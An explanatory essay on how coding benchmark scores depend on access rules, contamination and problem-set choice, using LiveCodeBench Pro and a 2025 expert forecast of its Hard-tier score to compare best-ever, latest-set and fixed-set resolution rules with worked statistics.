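# Benchmark access rules and AI forecasts: what a coding score means when models may return to earlier problems

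## Coding benchmarks, access rules and forecasting questions

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems with an automatic way of checking the answers. Researchers give the problems to an AI model, run the programs it writes, and report the percentage that work. Forecasters like these scores as a measure of progress because anyone can check a forecast against a public leaderboard.

A coding benchmark score depends on the model and on the benchmark's access rules, which are the conditions of the test: which problems the testers used, whether the model could have seen those problems or their solutions beforehand, and how many attempts and what tools it had. Two scores on what looks like the same test can come from different access rules, and a forecast of a score depends on the rules of the eventual test, even if nobody wrote them down. In late 2025, for example, a panel of experts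 forecast the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, a newer model's result on a single quarter's problems had already set a minimum for the answer.

### From problem statement to verdict

In contest programming, people race to write short programs that solve precisely stated puzzles, and a computer checks the results. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate their benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*, with a small puzzle of this kind. The program receives a list of positive whole numbers and must return the total number of times that the most frequent values occur. In the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, the values 3 and 4 each occur twice, so the answer is 2 + 2 = 4.

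The illustration includes a faulty program that only counts the values tied for first place, which gives 2 for the list above. The correction is to multiply that count by the number of times each of those values occurs. The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't change the answer on some lists. In 5, 7, 9, every value occurs once, so the faulty program gives the right answer, 3. If that list were the only test, the program would pass. Benchmarks therefore check each program against many hidden tests, which are inputs that the model never sees. Jain and colleagues use more than 18 per problem on average, some of them large enough that a correct but slow method runs out of time.

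Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, a ready-to-run version of the harder benchmark, documents each step from prompt to score. The prompt tells the model that it is a competitive programmer and that it should solve the problem in C++ within the stated time and memory limits. Software then extracts the C++ code from the model's reply and passes it to a judge program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do no damage. The judge runs the code on the hidden tests and returns a verdict. Only "Accepted", which requires every test to pass, counts as a solution. A program gets no credit if it fails a single test, crashes, uses too much memory or runs too long. An internal error in the judge also counts as a failure of the model.

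The usual summary of many verdicts is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single submitted answer each. Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often draw several answers per problem and average. Jain and colleagues draw ten; *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, averages over eight. If a model answers each of N problems n times, and gets cᵢ of the answers to problem i right, then

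pass@1 = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_N/n) / N.

If a model answers each of two problems ten times, and gets all ten answers right on one problem and three right on the other, its pass@1 is (1.0 + 0.3)/2, or 65%. The extra answers make the estimate steadier, but pass@1 still measures how often a single answer is correct. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct, so the same twenty answers would score 100% at k = 10.

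### LiveCodeBench and the dates of its problems

A benchmark that never changes is useful only for a short time. People copy its problems and solutions across the web, and developers train new models on web data, so a high score may eventually reflect memorization. This is called contamination, and it includes any test problems or solutions in a model's training data.

LiveCodeBench deals with contamination by dating its problems. Jain and colleagues collected them from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and compare each problem's contest date with the model's training cut-off, the date after which no material entered its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses the same reasoning, that a model can have trained on a problem's solution only if the contest took place before the cut-off. A tester who wants a clean result therefore keeps only the later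 problems. The 612 problems in the 2025 paper run from May 2023 to August 2024, so for a model with a cut-off at the end of 2023, the tester would keep those from January 2024 onwards. Where a developer publishes no cut-off, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is cautious because a model cannot have trained on anything that appeared after its release.

All this works only while new problems keep being added. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) still tests on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025 and presents them as recent. A model whose training data run into 2026 has no clean problems left in that range. The top scores have also moved close together. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026), now labelled an archived benchmark, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1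 first with 90.52% and the next two models within about a point.

The same version name can refer to different groups of problems. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* uses "V6" for the problems from February to May 2025, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses "v6" for 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. A forecast about "LiveCodeBench v6" could refer to either. It is safer to refer to a problem set, meaning a named and dated group of problems, and to give the dates.

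### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro* to be harder and less prone to contamination. By 25 April 2025 it had 584 problems, mainly from Codeforces, the ICPC series for university teams and the IOI series for school pupils, with a few from other university contests. They left out LeetCode because they considered its problems easier and especially prone to contamination. They also captured each problem during the live contest, before any accepted solution or discussion was online. This guards against a model with web access looking up the answer during the test, which contest dates alone do not prevent. The protection weakens over time, because a model that takes the test a year later faces problems whose solutions have been public for a year.

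The benchmark has three difficulty tiers, which follow the ratings that Codeforces gives to problems after a contest. These ratings sit on the same scale as the ratings of human contestants, a version of the Elo system from chess. A problem rated 2000 is one that a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving. Zheng and colleagues define the tiers as follows:

- Easy: a rating up to 2000. A world-class contestant typically needs about 15 minutes.
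- Medium: above 2000 and up to 3000. The solver has to combine two or more established algorithms with real mathematical reasoning.
- Hard: above 3000. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve such a problem, and sometimes even the strongest competitors do during the contest.

For a contestant with rating r and a problem with rating d, the formula is

probability of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

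Every 400 points of difference in rating change the odds by a factor of ten. The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116, which only about 1.5% of human contestants exceed. A problem rated 3000, the top of the Medium tier, is 884 points higher, so the odds against the model solving it are 10^(884/400), or about 162 to 1. That is a probability of 1/163, or roughly 0.6%. Every Hard problem has a higher rating than that, so by this formula the model should score at or near zero on the Hard tier.

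To rate a model, Zheng and colleagues treat it as a contestant and record which problems it solved and how each was rated. They then use the formula to find the value of r that best fits this record, starting from a bell-shaped prior assumption about r. Unlike a plain percentage, the result corrects for difficulty. For example, o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems about "two pointers", a technique for scanning lists, but only 37% of problems about segment trees, a data structure. The segment tree problems were much harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777, and the model's rating was higher for segment trees (2495) than for two pointers (1923).

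In June 2025 all 20 models in the paper scored 0% on the Hard tier. Zheng and colleagues state the access rule for this finding in their published abstract, where they write that the models worked "without external tools". The result is now out of date, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The old table also seems to cover fewer problems than the figure of 584 suggests. Its Easy and Medium percentages are all whole multiples of 1/71 after rounding, which points to 71 problems in each of those tiers.

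The benchmark has continued to grow through quarterly problem sets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists 166 problems for the first quarter of 2025 and 167 for the second, and reports results only on the Easy and Medium tiers. In the Inspect Evals version, testers can choose a quarter and a tier, and the problems are pooled if they choose neither. The choice affects the score a good deal. Inspect Evals lists LiveCodeBench Pro scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview of 92.1% on 89 Easy problems from the first quarter of 2025 and 60.7% on 56 Medium problems from the second. According to Inspect Evals, the public collection lacks the hidden tests for the third quarter, on which GPT-5.2 reached 33%, so an outsider could not simply rerun that set with this software.

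### Forecasting questions and median forecasts

A forecasting question is a question about the future whose answer somebody can establish on a stated date. Its resolution criteria specify how, when and from which source the answer will be determined. To "resolve" a question is to give it its final answer. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the large forecasting website Metaculus, calls resolution criteria the backbone of a question. It advises writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and provide for the case where that source stops publishing. It also recommends asking whether a genuine clairvoyant, who could see the future, could say for certain how the question resolved, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "How good will AI be at contest programming in 2030?" fails this test. "What will the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro be?" also fails,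 because the clairvoyant would have to ask which quarter's problems, which tier and how many attempts.

A forecasting question's criteria can specify the source and date of a score but leave the testing rules to whoever runs the benchmark. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across more than 100 subjects. The score is taken from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that day. Forecasters divide their probability among seven ranges, from "less than 40%" to "75% or more", and the text gives the record on 2 February 2026 as 38.3%. It does not mention tools or repeated attempts, so the question relies on the Center's practice for both. If the Center changed that practice, the question would measure something else with no change in its wording.

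Answers are often given as a median, a word with two uses that are easy to confuse. A single forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. At one point the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave a 34% chance to a score between 50% and 55%, a 45% chance to one between 55% and 65%, and a 21% chance to one between 65% and 75%. Added from the lowest range up, these chances pass 50% in the range from 55% to 65%, so the crowd's median lies there.

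*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey that later included the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast. On numerical questions, each expert typically gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The 50th is that expert's own median, and the published figure for "the median expert" is the median of these medians. If three experts answer 10%, 20% and 60%, the median expert is at 20%, and a higher third answer would not change that. Experts can still disagree widely around this figure. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the median expert expected a top score of 75% by 2030, while a quarter of the experts gave 60% or less and about as many expected at least 90%.

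The FrontierMath question asked for the highest accuracy any AI model would have achieved by a given date. That maximum cannot fall, which makes little difference on a benchmark whose problems stay the same. But LiveCodeBench Pro gets new problems every quarter, so it matters whether the old ones still count.

### Three ways of returning to earlier problems

The phrase "return to earlier problems" can refer to the scoring of the forecast, the model's past or the test itself. A forecasting question can allow any one of these and rule out the others.

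Scores on old problem sets may still count towards the answer to a forecasting question. Suppose a question asks for the highest score on Hard problems by the end of 2026. A model has scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and the next set is so difficult that no model scores above 20%. If the old set counts, the answer is at least 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute interprets its own question as including old sets. No model has to be retested for the old score to count, because that depends entirely on the resolution criteria.

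A model's training text may include the test problems, or its developers may have used them before the test. For example, if organisers post the solutions to a February 2025 contest the next day, and a developer gathers training text until June, a model tested on those problems in September may already have been trained on the answers. Even if the problems never enter the training text, developers can gradually fit a model to them by running the February set after every change and keeping only the changes that raise the score.

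During the test, the model may try again or use notes from earlier problems. In a separate LiveCodeBench exercise that Jain and colleagues call self-repair, a model whose first program fails receives the error message or a failing test and writes a corrected version. In the puzzle about the most frequent values, it would learn that its program gave 2 where the right answer was 4, and could add the missing multiplication. Jain and colleagues also report this result as pass@1, measured after the repair, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone that the model had a second try. With notes, a model working through forty problems in a row might save a routine from the third problem to a file and paste it into the thirtieth. It would still submit one answer per problem, but its score on the thirtieth would depend on which problems came before.

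## The 2025 expert forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The fourth survey, Wave 4, ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and asked about the best score on the Hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute then announced that the question would resolve to at least 33%, even if models did worse on later problem sets.

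### The forecasts

The experts on the panel are mainly AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Wave 4 was largely about the use of AI in AI research. Some experts believe that AI systems will become good enough at this work to speed up their own development, leading to an explosion of capabilities. The institute wanted forecasts about that mechanism, and it regards scores on hard coding tasks as a useful indicator of how much models could contribute. The scores are a limited indicator because contest problems are short, precisely stated and judged at once, while a researcher also has to choose what to work on and decide whether a result is meaningful.

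According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the Hard tier has 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. The median expert's forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 equal about two problems and five problems. The reader also reports that the leading models had each solved one problem, a score of 6.7%, when the question went out. So the median expert expected the score to roughly double by the end of 2026, and models to solve about three more problems over the following four years.

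Some panelists expected much more. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, or nine problems out of 15.

### Two readings of 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the quantity as "SOTA accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard)", where SOTA means state of the art. The post does not quote the full question, the background for panelists or their reasons for the coding forecast, and refers readers to a separate report for details. The description specifies a benchmark and a tier but no problem set, so it has at least two natural readings.

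Under a best-ever rule, the question resolves to the highest score that any eligible model has reached on any eligible problem set by the date, so the answer can't fall below the existing record. A forecaster whose median for 2026 is 14% thinks there is an even chance that a model will have scored above 14% on at least one quarter's problems by the end of that year. One such score is enough, even if the same model does badly on every later set.

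Under a latest-set rule, the question resolves to the best score on the newest problem set at the resolution date. Earlier scores are still evidence of how good the models are, but the answer can be lower than they are. A median of 14% then means an even chance that the best model will solve more than 14% of a problem set that did not yet exist when the panelists answered.

Scores on the latest problem set could fall even while models improve, because the Hard tier has no upper limit on difficulty. By the benchmark's formula, a contestant with an even chance of solving a problem rated 3000 has about a 5% chance of solving one rated 3500. Several problems rated near 3500 in one quarter's set would lower scores sharply.

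The best score on any set is always at least as high as the best score on the newest set. A consistent forecaster's median should therefore be at least as high under the best-ever rule as under the latest-set rule, and it could be much higher. If some panelists were forecasting the best score on the newest set, resolving the question by the best-ever rule would make their forecasts look lower than they intended.

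Even the newest set was hard to identify in December 2025. That month *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of language models from the chip company NVIDIA, described the sets for the first and second quarters of 2025 as the two most recent, but the institute's post refers to a set for the third quarter. A likely explanation is that outside teams had no hidden tests for the third quarter.

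The leaderboard may not settle the matter either. ooai-llm's *Source code for ooai_llm.benchmarks.livecodebench_pro* documents an unofficial program for reading it. The program's request for the models' pass rates specifies the Easy, Medium or Hard tier but has no field for a quarter. Anyone resolving a question this way would presumably get the results for whichever problems the website was using that day.

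Regular panelists may have assumed the best-ever rule, because the panel's FrontierMath question had used it explicitly. But a panelist who looked up LiveCodeBench Pro would have found that its problems change, and could have taken the question to mean the leaderboard as it would stand at the end of 2026. The institute's post quotes no panelist on this point, so it is not evidence that anyone misread the question.

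### The minimum of 33%

OpenAI announced GPT‑5.2 in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed. Panelists who answered in November made their forecasts without knowing about the model. Those who answered in the last few days could have known about it, although the institute places GPT‑5.2's LiveCodeBench Pro result after the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar case in spring 2026, when a new model came close to the panel's end-of-year forecast on another benchmark before that survey had closed.

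The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change and that scores on later sets may be below 33%. It still writes that "the resolution of this question will be at least 33%", which in effect means that the question resolves to the best score achieved so far. This rules out the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026. It also makes 33% the lowest possible answer for the end of 2030, although the median expert had put it in the middle of the range of outcomes for that date.

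The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. It adds that forecasts were also too low on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a finding it describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Under the best-ever rule, this conclusion seems right. A well-calibrated forecaster should see half of all results land above the median, so a result there doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad. A score of 33% would be stronger evidence of a bad forecast if it were near the top of the experts' range for 2026, but the post does not give that range. The 2030 forecast helps because someone who thinks a score has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030 presumably gives it only a small chance of arriving around the end of 2025. The conclusion applies less well to the more optimistic panelists. The quarter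 of superforecasters who expected 60% or more by 2030 may not have been very surprised by an early 33%.

Under a latest-set rule, nobody could score the 2026 forecast until the end of the year. GPT-5.2's result would not set a minimum for the final score, but it would still be a good reason to raise the forecast. A model that solves five of 15 problems in one quarter will probably solve more than two of 15 in another, and newer models should do better still.

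### Four models and three problems

The reader's comment under the institute's post raises a separate doubt about how much the jump to 33% shows about AI as a whole. The LiveCodeBench Pro website lists the verdict on each model's solution to every problem, as well as the model's total. ooai-llm documents a request that returns these verdicts for one model and one tier, so anyone can check which problems a group of models has collectively solved.

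According to the comment, the top four models had each solved one Hard problem when the question went out. Together they had solved three different problems out of 15, or 20%. GPT-5.2 then solved five, and the reader counts this as adding only two problems to the total.

| Hard problems solved, out of 15 | Before GPT-5.2 | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1 (6.7%) | 5 (33%) |
| All these models together | 3 (20%) | 5 (33%) |

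The reader takes this to mean that AI capabilities overall improved less than the individual scores suggest. This is a fair point about the old record, since a score of 6.7% understated what the leading models could do between them. Each of the four may also have had a small chance of solving each of several Hard problems and happened to solve one, in which case their scores were partly luck.

Still, the combined figure of 20% gives the older models four tries at each problem, one per model, so it resembles a pass@4 score, and the reader compares it with the score of one model. The count of two new problems is also correct only if GPT-5.2 solved all three of the earlier ones. If it had solved just one of them, four of its five would have been new, and the combined total would be seven. So if the reader's count is right, GPT-5.2 alone solved every problem that the four older models had solved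 together, plus two that none of them had solved. That looks like a substantial improvement to anyone who uses one model at a time.

The combined total does not make the median forecast correct either. The question was about the best model's accuracy, so a total over several models would not count. If it had counted, the answer would already have been 20% when the survey opened, higher than the forecast of 14%.

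The comment is most useful for showing how few problems the case depends on. If GPT-5.2 had failed three of the five problems it solved, it would have scored 13%, almost exactly the median expert's forecast for 2026.

### Hard scores on another problem set

GPT-5.2 appears to score much lower on problems from a different quarter. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, a page that collects published results, covers the set from the first quarter of 2025. Many of its entries date from March 2026. The top row, apparently GPT-5.2's, lists 96.6, 75 and 5.9 in unlabeled columns.

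The problem counts make it fairly clear which difficulty tier each column covers. *Nemotron-Cascade* lists 166 problems for this quarter, and Inspect Evals lists 89 Easy ones. A score of 96.6% is 86 out of 89, so the first column fits the Easy tier. The second column fits a tier of 60 problems, where 75% would be 45 problems. That leaves 17 problems for the Hard tier, and one out of 17 is 5.9%. Some weaker models have 0.7% in the last column, which fits one success in 136 attempts, with eight attempts at each of the 17 problems.

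| Problem set | Hard problems | Best Hard score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 17 | 5.9% | 1 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15 | 33% | 5 |

If the top row is GPT-5.2's, the same model solved 1 of the 17 Hard problems from the first quarter and 5 of the 15 from the third. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because the first quarter's problems had been public for longer and contamination should have raised the score on those more. The third quarter's problems may have been easier, or the testers may have used different settings. Chance could also account for part of the gap, given how few problems there are. The choice of problem set would have changed the verdict on the experts. If the question had covered only the first quarter's problems, the top score on this list would have been 5.9%, and the median forecast of 14% would have looked optimistic.

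### Later results in 2026

Many later results come in forms other than a Hard percentage. One of them is the contest-style rating that Zheng and colleagues devised for the benchmark. On that scale the aggregator Codesota lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2176, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. The formula for a contestant's chance of solving a problem turns these ratings into rough expectations for the Hard tier:

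| Model | Rating | Chance on a problem rated 3000 | Rated 3200 | Rated 3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2176 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2439 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2887 | 34% | 14% | 3% |

All Hard problems have ratings above 3000, so the column for 3000 gives an upper limit on the score the formula predicts for the tier. A model would need a rating of at least about 2685 for its expected score to reach 14%. Gemini 3 Pro is rated well below that and Gemini 3.1 Pro well above it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro could still score below 14% in a quarter whose Hard problems were mostly rated above 3200. These ratings support the institute's view that progress was faster than the median expert expected, and they are based on more than the 15 problems from one quarter. They don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat GPT-5.2's 33%, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected score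 on a real set of Hard problems is below 34%.

Other testers report one percentage for the whole benchmark. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on LiveCodeBench Pro, allowing one answer per problem and averaging the scores over eight runs. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 came first with 83.8%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 78.2%. These figures are far above 33%, but they cover problems of every difficulty, so they cannot raise the minimum for the Wave 4 question. In the set from the first quarter of 2025, 149 of the 166 problems seem to be Easy or Medium, so a model could score almost 90% without solving any Hard problems.

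Contest results from 2026 are even stronger, though the access rules were different. Ficek and colleagues also ran a specialised system on the problems of the 2026 IOI, the international olympiad for school pupils, before the organisers made them public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same time limits, internet restrictions and submission limits as the contestants. The IOI gives partial credit and lets contestants resubmit after a failure, whereas a Hard score on LiveCodeBench Pro counts only complete solutions and normally allows one answer per problem.

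A system of many AI agents would depart even further from those rules. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some agents propose solutions, others look for flaws in them, and others combine the proposals in light of the criticism. The system can also run code and give the agents the results. If someone ran such a system on the Hard tier before the end of 2026, the institute would have to decide whether its score counts as a model's accuracy.

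## Which results count: best score ever, latest set or fixed set

The minimum of 33% exists only because the Forecasting Research Institute counts the best score on any quarter's problems. A forecasting question can instead be based only on scores on the newest problems, or on those from one quarter chosen in advance.

### The three rules as formulas

Let a(m, s) be the share of the Hard problems in problem set s that model m solves under the agreed access rules. Let M(t) be the eligible models that somebody has tested by date t, and S(t) the eligible problem sets that the organisers have published by then. The answer at date t is:

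- Best-ever rule: B(t) = the maximum of a(m, s) over all m in M(t) and all s in S(t).
- Latest-set rule: L(t) = the maximum of a(m, sₜ) over all m in M(t), where sₜ is the newest set in S(t).
- Fixed-set rule: F(t) = the maximum of a(m, s\*) over all m in M(t), where s\* is a set that the question names in advance.

The best score ever, B(t), never falls, because the group of models M(t) and the group of problem sets S(t) only grow with time, and adding a member to a group can't lower its maximum. The best score on a fixed set, F(t), never falls either, because the problems stay the same while the group of models grows. The best score on the latest set, L(t), can't fall while the same set remains the newest. When the next set replaces it, every model needs a new score, and the best of these may be lower than the old one.

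A real leaderboard can break these guarantees. Manifold, a site where users trade on forecasts, has a question called *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* that follows a fixed-set rule. It covers the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, and resolves to the highest score on the official leaderboard on 1 January 2027. If the leaderboard's owners removed the top entry in December, the answer would fall even though the problems had not changed.

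### The record as a minimum

Under the best-ever rule, a forecaster should give no probability to scores below the present record. If r is the record and N is the best result that anyone will add before the deadline, the final answer is the larger of the two. For any score x,

P(answer ≤ x) = 0 if x < r, and P(answer ≤ x) = P(N ≤ x) if x ≥ r.

Suppose the record is 33%, one more problem set will appear before the deadline, and nobody will rerun the old ones. A forecaster's median for the best score on the new set is 27%, and she sees a 60% chance that it will be 33% or lower. With the same beliefs about the models, her median forecast is 27% under the latest-set rule and 33% under the best-ever rule. Under the best-ever rule, she gives a 60% chance that the result will be exactly 33%, because the record can't fall, and spreads the other 40% over higher scores.

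The smallest possible improvement on the record depends on the number of problems in the set. The next possible score above 33% is 40% with 15 problems, 35% with 17 and 38% with 13.

### How much 15 problems can tell

A result of five out of 15 is an exact record of what happened, and a question about the best score ever can resolve to it without any margin of error. But it is a very rough estimate of how good the model is.

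A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. The exact version, named after Clopper and Pearson, covers the long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For five problems solved out of 15, the interval runs from 11.8% to 61.6%, because a model with a success rate of 11.8% would solve five or more only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 61.6% would solve five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

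The calculation assumes that the 15 problems are a random sample of Hard problems and that the outcomes are independent. Even under those assumptions, the interval includes the panel's median forecast of 14% for 2026. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. To estimate a success rate near 33% to within five points, a tester would need about 340 problems, which would take the organisers nearly six years to collect at 15 a quarter.

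### The best of several sets

The best-ever rule adds a second effect, because it picks out the luckiest result. Take a model that solves each Hard problem with a probability of 10%. On one set of 15 problems, it scores 20% or more (at least three problems) with a probability of 18%. If q is that probability, the chance of reaching 20% on at least one of k independent sets is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Independent sets | Chance that the best score is at least 20% | Chance that it is at least 33% |
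|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 12% |

With four sets a year, a model that never improves would probably reach 20% on at least one set in the first year. Over ten sets, its average score would still be about 10%, but its best score would average 23%. Part of the rise in any best-ever record therefore comes from the number of sets.

A model's best result can be far above its usual one. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* estimates how its model would have done against human contestants in 40 Codeforces contests between January and July 2025, with up to eight submissions per problem. The model's overall rating was 2320. In Hello 2025 it would have placed 13th of 16,703 entrants, for a rating of 3449. In Ethflow Round 1 it would have placed 1,727th of 16,234, for a rating of 1898. Reporting only the best contest would put the model more than 1,100 points above its overall rating.

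*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides an early example. OpenAI simulated each of ten recent Codeforces contests 100 times, with ten attempts per problem. In roughly half of the simulations, the tested model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of zero and lowered the average. But GPT-4's highest rating in a single contest was about 1300.

### Repeated runs on the same problems

The 87% figure assumes ten independent results. Ten runs of one model on the same problem set are usually far from independent, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again. In the extreme case, the model always solves certain problems and never solves the others. Every run then gives the same score, and the chance of scoring at least 20% stays at 18% however many times the tester repeats the run.

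Data on OpenAI's o3 suggest that the truth lies somewhere in between. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists how many of o3's 1,162 answers to each problem were correct. For six of the problems with a Codeforces rating of 2300, the counts were:

| Problem | Correct answers out of 1,162 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 E | 6 | 0.5% |
| 1943 C | 160 | 14% |
| 1965 C | 313 | 27% |
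| 1942 E | 347 | 30% |
| 1919 F1 | 1,090 | 94% |
| 1967 C | 1,116 | 96% |

Codeforces rates all six problems as equally difficult for people, but o3 almost never solved one of them and almost always solved two others. Across the six, the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same problem is about 0.58, where 0 means the outcomes are independent and 1 means they always agree. A second run on the same problems therefore adds some new information, but much less than a run on new ones.

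This correlation also limits what averaging can do. If ρ is the correlation and a tester averages n runs, the variance of the score is that of a single run multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

A model that solves 10% of problems on average has a standard deviation of 7.7 points on a single run of 15 problems. If it had the same 10% chance on every problem, the correlation ρ would be zero, and averaging eight runs would reduce the standard deviation to 2.7 points. The model would then score 20% or more less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 18% for a single run. With ρ at 0.58, the standard deviation would only fall to 6.1 points, because averaging reduces the luck in the model's answers but not the luck in which problems the contest organisers set.

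The Hard tier may have a different correlation, since its problems are much harder than those six. But a question about the best score ever that accepts both single runs and averages still favours single runs, because their scores vary more and so are more likely to set a record.

New sets avoid this difficulty because their problems are new. If a model's chances vary only from problem to problem, with an average of 10%, the figure of 87% for ten sets still holds exactly. But the figure changes if some sets are harder than others. Suppose the model has a 5% chance on each problem in half of the sets and a 15% chance in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the chance of scoring at least 20% on one or more of ten sets rises to 91%, mostly because of the easier sets.

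### Differences between quarterly sets

A comparison table in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows that the scores in Wizwand's top row belong to GPT-5.2 at its high setting. The table lists the same three figures for the first quarter of 2025 and confirms that the last is for the Hard tier. It also gives scores for the second quarter, although the report's description of its tests mentions only the Easy and Medium tiers.

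| Model | Medium, first quarter | Medium, second quarter | Hard, first quarter | Hard, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 75.0% | 59.6% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.0% | 45.6% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| o4-mini (high) | 51.7% | 29.8% | 0% | 0% |

The second-quarter percentages fit a set of 97 Easy, 57 Medium and 13 Hard problems, which add up to the 167 the report lists. GPT-5.2 thus solved three of the 13 Hard problems. NVIDIA's researchers averaged eight runs for their own model but don't say how many they used for GPT-5.2. All six of GPT-5.2's scores, for three tiers in each of two quarters, correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they probably come from a single run.

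Together with the five of 15 from the third quarter, that gives three Hard scores for GPT-5.2:

| Problem set | Solved | Score | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 0.1% to 28.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3 of 13 | 23.1% | 5.0% to 53.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5 of 15 | 33% | 11.8% to 61.6% |

The Hard scores on their own are weak evidence that the two sets differ in difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved one of 17 Hard problems from the first quarter and five of 15 from the third. The second success rate is more than five times the first, but their intervals overlap a great deal. If the model had the same chance on every problem in both sets, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

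The Medium tier is better evidence because it has about four times as many problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares 15 models, one of them both with and without tools, and all 16 Medium scores are lower in the second quarter than in the first. These declines aren't independent, since all the models faced the same problems. But they suggest that the second quarter's Medium problems were harder for models in general, although contamination may have made the older set look easier.

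GPT-5.2's Medium score fell 15 points between those quarters while its Hard score rose 17. A forecaster can't adjust for this by labelling a whole quarter easy or hard, because one tier may become harder while another becomes easier.

### Falling ratings in successive contests

The contests can also change in ways that lower models' ratings more than people's. Zheng and colleagues tracked three models over successive contests and found that all three models' ratings fell sharply in the more recent ones. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds and ended at around 1400. Human contestants' ratings rarely fall that much.

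The drop from 2300 to 1900 cuts a model's chance of solving a problem rated 2300 from 50% to 9%. Since the ratings correct for difficulty, harder problems alone shouldn't cause such a drop.

Zheng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the fall. Contest organisers may be choosing problems that exploit current models' weaknesses, to make cheating with AI harder, or the style of contests may be shifting for other reasons. The first explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, and the fall is partly as large as it is because it is measured from the peak. In a noisy series, a model's best contest was probably a lucky one, so some decline afterwards is likely.

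Scores also depend on the mix of contests. On Codeforces' Educational Rounds, which favour textbook methods, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2235. On the combined rounds, which are open to contestants of every level and tend to need more original ideas, its rating was 1840. These ratings imply that its chance of solving a problem rated 2000 would be 79% in an Educational Round and 28% in a combined round. A quarter with more Educational Rounds could therefore produce higher scores even if its problems had the same difficulty ratings.

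### When the best-ever rule fits

The best-ever rule suits the question of whether AI has ever reached a certain level. One good enough result settles it, nobody has to rerun old models, and the answer stands even if the benchmark closes. A safety researcher may care more about when models first became capable of something than about how they score in an average quarter.

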